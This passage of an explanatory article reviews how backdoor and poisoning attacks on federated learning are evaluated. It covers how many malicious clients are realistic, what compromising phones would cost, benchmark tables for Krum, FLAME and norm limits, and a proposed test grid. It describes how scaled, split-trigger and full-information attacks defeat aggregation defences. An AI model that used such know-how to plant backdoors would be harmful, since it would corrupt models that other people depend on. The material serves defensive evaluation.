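| Trimmed mean | 82.6% | 0.8% |
| Median of each parameter | 59.5% | 49.8% |
| Krum | 5.1% | 75.8% |
| FoolsGold | 86.5% | 100% |

The scaled attack is clearly stronger when there is no defence but far weaker against a norm limit or a trimmed mean, so a researcher who tested only the scaled attack would have approved both defences.

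Krum's result is harder to interpret. Dao and colleagues explain that Krum selected the scaled updates because they were close to each other, though far from the honest ones. By Krum's formula, a distant group in a cohort of ten can be selected only if it has at least six members. The attackers were probably a majority in that round, which Krum is not designed to withstand. But that would make the trimmed mean's success difficult to explain. On handwritten characters, Krum limited the one-round attack's success rate to 0.6%.

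Adding attackers can also help a defence. In the FedAMM tests, FoolsGold, which looks for clients that act alike, did better with 60% malicious clients than with 40%.

### Many attackers with weak attacks

Attackers' strength depends on their access to each device as well as the number of devices they control. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes attackers who can only change a device's data from those who break into its software. Only the second kind can see the global model and send arbitrary updates, but breaking in costs much more per device, so they should control fewer devices. A test in which 40% of clients send arbitrary updates assumes the greatest access and more clients than either kind of attacker is likely to control.

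Many published tests use a large number of attackers but are otherwise easy for the defence. *On the Pitfalls of Security Evaluation of Robust Federated Learning* (Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 50 defence papers from the previous five years. Almost 40% used only simple attacks, such as random noise or flipped labels, which are known to work poorly even when the attacker has many clients. Close to half gave all clients similar data. Khan and colleagues call compromising 20% of clients unreasonable in practice, but used that share themselves to match earlier work.

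The outcome can depend on the dataset. Khan and colleagues attacked a trimmed mean on three datasets, each time with 20% malicious clients trying to make the model less accurate. Accuracy fell only from 98.7% to 96.7% on MNIST, but from 82% to 50% on CIFAR-10 and from 82% to 65% on FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters sorted by writer. Withstanding many attackers on MNIST is therefore weak evidence that a defense will hold on harder tasks.

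*Decoding FL Defenses* (Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2025) extended this work to six common pitfalls: easy datasets, similar clients, slow training algorithms, naive attacks, a narrow range of settings and unfair measures of success. Slow training, a less obvious problem, gives attackers more rounds to act, so it can make an undefended system look more vulnerable, and a new defence more necessary, than they are.

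Both reviews tested attacks on general accuracy, so their figures do not apply to backdoors. But the same choices of data and attack can make a backdoor defence look stronger than it is.

### Sampled and forced participation

Sun and colleagues compared random sampling with a fixed schedule that produced the same average number of malicious updates. With 30 clients per round and 3.3% of users compromised, a round contains one attacker on average, so the fixed schedule put exactly one in every round. With 0.33% compromised, it put one in every tenth round.

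The two schedules gave similar results, though the fixed one was slightly more effective. Under random sampling with 3.3% of clients compromised, about 36% of rounds contain no attacker and 26% contain two or more. Honest clients could repair the model in the rounds without attackers. Attackers in the same round split a single replacement between them, so the extra ones added little. This probably explains the small difference. The number of attackers mattered far more than the schedule, and the backdoor weakened when the compromised share fell below 1%.

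Forcing attackers to take part is a reasonable shortcut if it keeps their average participation rate unchanged, but not if it puts every compromised client into every round.

A fixed schedule also lets researchers imitate rare attackers, for example by sending one malicious update every ten rounds, without simulating millions of phones. But one attacker among 30 clients sends 3.3% of the round's updates, compared with 0.1% for one among 1,000. Under the same norm limit, the attacker in the small simulation can shift the model 33 times as far, so the test still overstates the danger to a large system.

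The attackers' schedule may matter more when they depend on each other. Under random sampling, Dao and colleagues compared a complete trigger with one split among attackers, with the same total number of pixels. Without a defence, the complete trigger reached 58.2% on CIFAR-10 and the split one 37.8%. On FEMNIST the rates were 65.2% and 0.2%. This reversed the ranking in the paper that introduced the split attack, where attackers took part on a coordinated schedule. When Dao and colleagues imposed similar conditions, the split attack became stronger and lasted longer.

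They conclude that the pieces reinforce each other only when attackers take part together. The attackers' training settings could also explain part of the gap, since Lian and colleagues later found that a similar gap on small networks mostly disappeared when the attackers trained for longer.

### How many clients an attacker could control

For systems that run on phones, Shejwalkar and colleagues consider it realistic for attackers to control up to 0.1% of the phones if they poison data, and up to 0.01% if they write the updates themselves. Earlier studies of attacks on general accuracy used shares of 20% to 50%. The lower figures come from surveys and discussions with experts, not from counts of compromised phones. Two of the four researchers worked at Google, which runs such a system.

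Their main argument is that compromising enough phones would be expensive and difficult. The attacker would have to buy phones at about $25 each, break into them, avoid detection and keep the malicious code compatible with an app that changes often. Someone who controlled that many phones could make money more directly through bank fraud or ransomware. An insider at the app's developer might reach a share above 10%, but would probably control the server too, in which case no acceptance criterion would help.

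The table applies their price to ten million phones, with 1,000 selected per round. The costs cover only the phones.

| Compromised share | Phones | Cost of phones | Average malicious updates per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1,000 | $25,000 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 10,000 | $250,000 | 1 |
| 1% | 100,000 | $2.5 million | 10 |
| 40% | 4 million | $100 million | 400 |

A fixed percentage of malicious clients is a poor guide across systems of different sizes, because 1,000 phones are 0.01% of ten million clients but 10% of ten thousand. An attacker with the same budget may therefore control a much larger share of a small app's clients. The app's operator should first estimate how many devices an attacker could control, then calculate the share.

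Shejwalkar and colleagues found that norm limits, Multi-Krum and trimmed means kept the loss of accuracy to 1% or less on three datasets at the shares of compromised clients they consider realistic. The norm limit was about as effective as the rules that need more computation. The researchers also ran the strongest attack for 5,000 rounds with 0.1% of clients compromised. Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean withstood it, but accuracy under the norm limit gradually fell by less than 5%.

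Their claim that even plain averaging is highly robust needs more caution, because they measured damage by the highest accuracy the model reached in any round. A model that reached 85% before an attacker ruined it would count as unharmed. They acknowledge that a single unrestricted malicious update can stop a plainly averaged model from learning, so this measure probably hides serious failures. They also report conflicting figures for plain averaging on FEMNIST with 0.01% of clients compromised: a loss of ten percentage points in the introduction, but about two in the results section.

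None of these experiments tested backdoors. Honest training counteracts an attacker who wants to lower accuracy on ordinary inputs, but it does little to counteract a backdoor on rare inputs. Even at 0.01%, the system in the table would receive about 100 malicious updates in 1,000 rounds, and without a defence one scaled update could be enough to insert a backdoor.

A norm limit changes this considerably. With the limit of 0.86 that Lycklama and colleagues used for their digit model, 100 malicious updates in cohorts of 1,000 could shift the model by a total of at most 0.09. The patient attacker in their experiment could shift it by about 2.2 before a rare backdoor reached 50%. Lengths do not transfer exactly between models, but a 25-fold difference suggests that a norm limit offers a wide margin in a large system with few attackers.

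Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that an attack through written updates is unlikely among organisations such as banks or hospitals, because contracts bind them and professionals maintain their software. Their argument concerns how often such attacks happen, not how much harm one would do. In their 2023 review, Khan and colleagues add that many small and medium-sized systems use standard software libraries, and that attackers could poison these effectively, for example by breaking into the communication channels.

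Deployed systems include both kinds. In 2025, Khan and colleagues listed Google's Gboard, Apple's Siri and the Chinese bank WeBank, which uses federated learning to predict credit risk. In 2021, Shejwalkar and colleagues wrote that deployed applications used only plain averaging. Gboard's developers have since clipped updates for privacy, which also limits what a malicious phone can do.

### An attacker who sees every honest update

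Fenaux and colleagues also counted how many of 20 clients their full-information attacker needed to control to defeat each defence. This attacker sees all honest updates in a round before sending its own. The table shows their results on CIFAR-10 with similar clients. A defence counts as defeated if the backdoor worked on more than half of the triggered images. Multi-Metrics is a rule that combines three measures of the distance between models.

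| Defence | Malicious clients needed | Attack success with that number | Attack success with eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 1 | 97.3% | Over 99.9% |
| Norm limit | 1 | 90.5% | Over 99.9% |
| Median-of-means | 2 | 99.8% | Over 99.9% |
| FLAME | 2 | 55.6% | 98.3% |
| Multi-Metrics | 4 | 98.9% | 99.3% |

At the settings tested, each rule accepted updates that planted a working backdoor. This refutes any claim that one of these rules keeps out every backdoor as long as most clients are honest. The number of malicious clients needed to defeat a rule varies with the data. Defeating FLAME took two here, four when clients had heterogeneous data and eight on MNIST. Fenaux and colleagues also designed attacks on six other defences, including AlignIns, but did not run them. They expect the attacks to work because these defences resemble the ones they broke.

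How much this matters in practice depends on what the attacker needs to know. To get around a norm limit, the attacker needs to know only the limit, but the attack on Krum uses the honest updates to work out what Krum will select. A real attacker could only estimate those updates from its own clients, and the estimate would be worse when data varies between clients. Repeating the experiment with an attacker that sees only its own clients' updates would show how much the attack's success depends on seeing the honest ones.

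One malicious client in 20 is plausible for a group of hospitals but not for a large phone system. The hospitals should therefore take the results for one and two malicious clients seriously, even if they doubt that an attacker could read the other hospitals' updates.

A defence that survives this attacker has passed a much better test than one that survives a naive attack by 40% of clients, because this attacker searches for the defence's weak point. The combined defences that held against eight malicious clients have the strongest evidence of this kind. However, the attacks targeted the filter during training and were not adapted separately to the fine-tuning that followed. Fenaux and colleagues argue that the best attack on the filter is also the best attack on the combination, but this assumes that an update's distance from the honest ones determines how hard the backdoor is to remove.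 An attack designed against both stages might do better.

The comparison with cryptography also has limits. Cryptographers can often prove that breaking a scheme is as hard as solving a well-studied mathematical problem, which covers attacks nobody has thought of yet. Longer keys also add little burden for users. A backdoor test covers only the attacks that researchers ran, and a stricter defence can lower accuracy by several points or exclude honest clients. An operator who expects one malicious phone in 10,000 could reasonably decide that withstanding 40% malicious phones is not worth these drawbacks.

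### Rankings under common conditions

In BackFed, the benchmark by Dao and colleagues, the attacker controls 10% of clients and poisons about a third of each of those clients' training batches. The server draws each cohort at random and has no clean data, and the attacker does not know which rule the server uses. These conditions are more realistic than forced participation, but in a system of ten million phones, the attacker would still have to control a million of them.

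Because every attack starts after convergence, researchers can reuse one trained model for many tests. This timing makes the test harder for defences in one way, since backdoors planted after convergence tend to last. It also makes the test easier, since thresholds are never tested against attackers while honest updates are still large and changing.

The common conditions changed the ranking of several defences. The table gives results for a fixed pixel trigger. The defence DeepSight inspects clients' models for signs of a backdoor and then clusters them. "Correct rejections" is the share of rejected updates that were malicious, counted only in rounds with at least one attacker.

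| Rule | Malicious updates caught, CIFAR-10 | Correct rejections, CIFAR-10 | Malicious updates caught, FEMNIST | Correct rejections, FEMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Krum | 83.0% | 83.0% | 26.3% | 26.3% |
| FLAME | 11.5% | 4.1% | 69.4% | 13.5% |
| DeepSight | 10.4% | 6.7% | 93.7% | 58.1% |

When ten of 100 clients are malicious and each round draws ten, about 15% of the updates in rounds with an attacker are malicious. Rejecting updates at random would have been correct about 15% of the time, and on CIFAR-10 the rejections by FLAME and DeepSight were correct less often than that. The attack success rate was 84% under FLAME, against 58% without a defence. In the study by Lian and colleagues, which used the same dataset and type of network, FLAME had caught 78% of malicious updates, but the attackers there trained for longer and were probably easier to recognise.

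Multi-Krum, which Dao and colleagues call the best detector, was best only on CIFAR-10, and DeepSight was far better on FEMNIST. Multi-Krum also relied on information that a real operator would not have. The server knew the exact number of malicious updates in each round and rejected that many, so the false rejection rate in rounds without attackers was 0% by design.

In a later version of the benchmark, Dao and colleagues report that errors in the published code of several attacks had inflated their results. They also found that most attacks need so much computation that a server could hinder them by setting a time limit for each round. Unlimited training time is another unrealistic assumption about attackers, and researchers can easily overlook it when they simulate clients on fast hardware.

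### A grid of tests

A better test would vary each kind of strength separately. The following grid uses 100 clients and 20 per round.

| Factor | Settings |
|---|---|
| Compromised clients | 1, 5, 10, 20 or 40 |
| Participation | Random sampling, or a fixed schedule with the same average |
| Scaling | None, or any factor the attacker chooses |
| Start of the attack | Round 1, or after convergence |
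| Knowledge | Does not know the defence, or knows the rule and its threshold |

Under the fixed schedule, a lone attacker takes part in every fifth round, and the larger groups supply 1, 2, 4 or 8 updates in every round. When the attack starts late, the compromised clients should take part honestly until then, so that defences based on history face attackers with a good record. The grid has 80 combinations with five random seeds each, which makes 400 runs per dataset. That is a lot, but less than half of the 875 runs in the study by Lian and colleagues. For the combinations in which the defence holds, researchers could add attackers who see the honest updates.

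The attackers should be able to tune their training and scaling for every combination, using separate seeds. A stronger attacker should then do at least as well as a weaker one, because it can carry out the same attack. An attacker with 40 clients can imitate one with five, one that can choose its scaling can choose none, an early attacker can wait, and an informed attacker can ignore what it knows. If the stronger attacker does clearly worse, its attack was badly designed, and the weaker attacker's success rate is the better estimate for both. This does not apply to the two participation schedules, because neither includes the other.

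An operator with limited computing power can start with the combinations closest to its own system. For a phone system, these are the smallest shares of compromised clients, with random sampling. For a group of 20 hospitals, the most important case is one malicious client that knows the rule and participates in every round.

For each combination, researchers should report:

- **Malicious updates:** how many the attackers sent, how many the server accepted, and how much weight these had in the average.
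- **False rejections:** the rate in rounds with attackers, the rate in rounds without them, and the rate for the clients rejected most often. BackdoorIndicator, which uses a hidden test task to find backdoored models, caught every malicious update in one of Dao and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests. In rounds without attackers, it rejected 99.1% of honest updates.
- **Attack success before the attack:** some triggers fool even a clean model. Dao and colleagues found that an attack called IBA, which trains a network to generate its triggers, worked on up to 60% of CIFAR-10 test images before any malicious client had taken part. No acceptance criterion could prevent that.
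- **Attack success during and after the attack:** the average over the last 30 rounds of the attack, the highest value, and the value after a fixed number of honest rounds. One rule that reverses changes on which clients disagree had an average of 11% over the last 30 rounds, although the backdoor had reached 100% at its peak.
- **Clean accuracy:** the accuracy with the defence and no attackers, compared with plain averaging, for all clients and for those whose updates the server often rejects.
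- **Results for each seed:** an average can hide a few complete failures. If an attack fails in all five runs, its true chance of success could still be as high as 45% at the usual 95% confidence level. After 20 failures in 20 runs, the upper limit is 14%.
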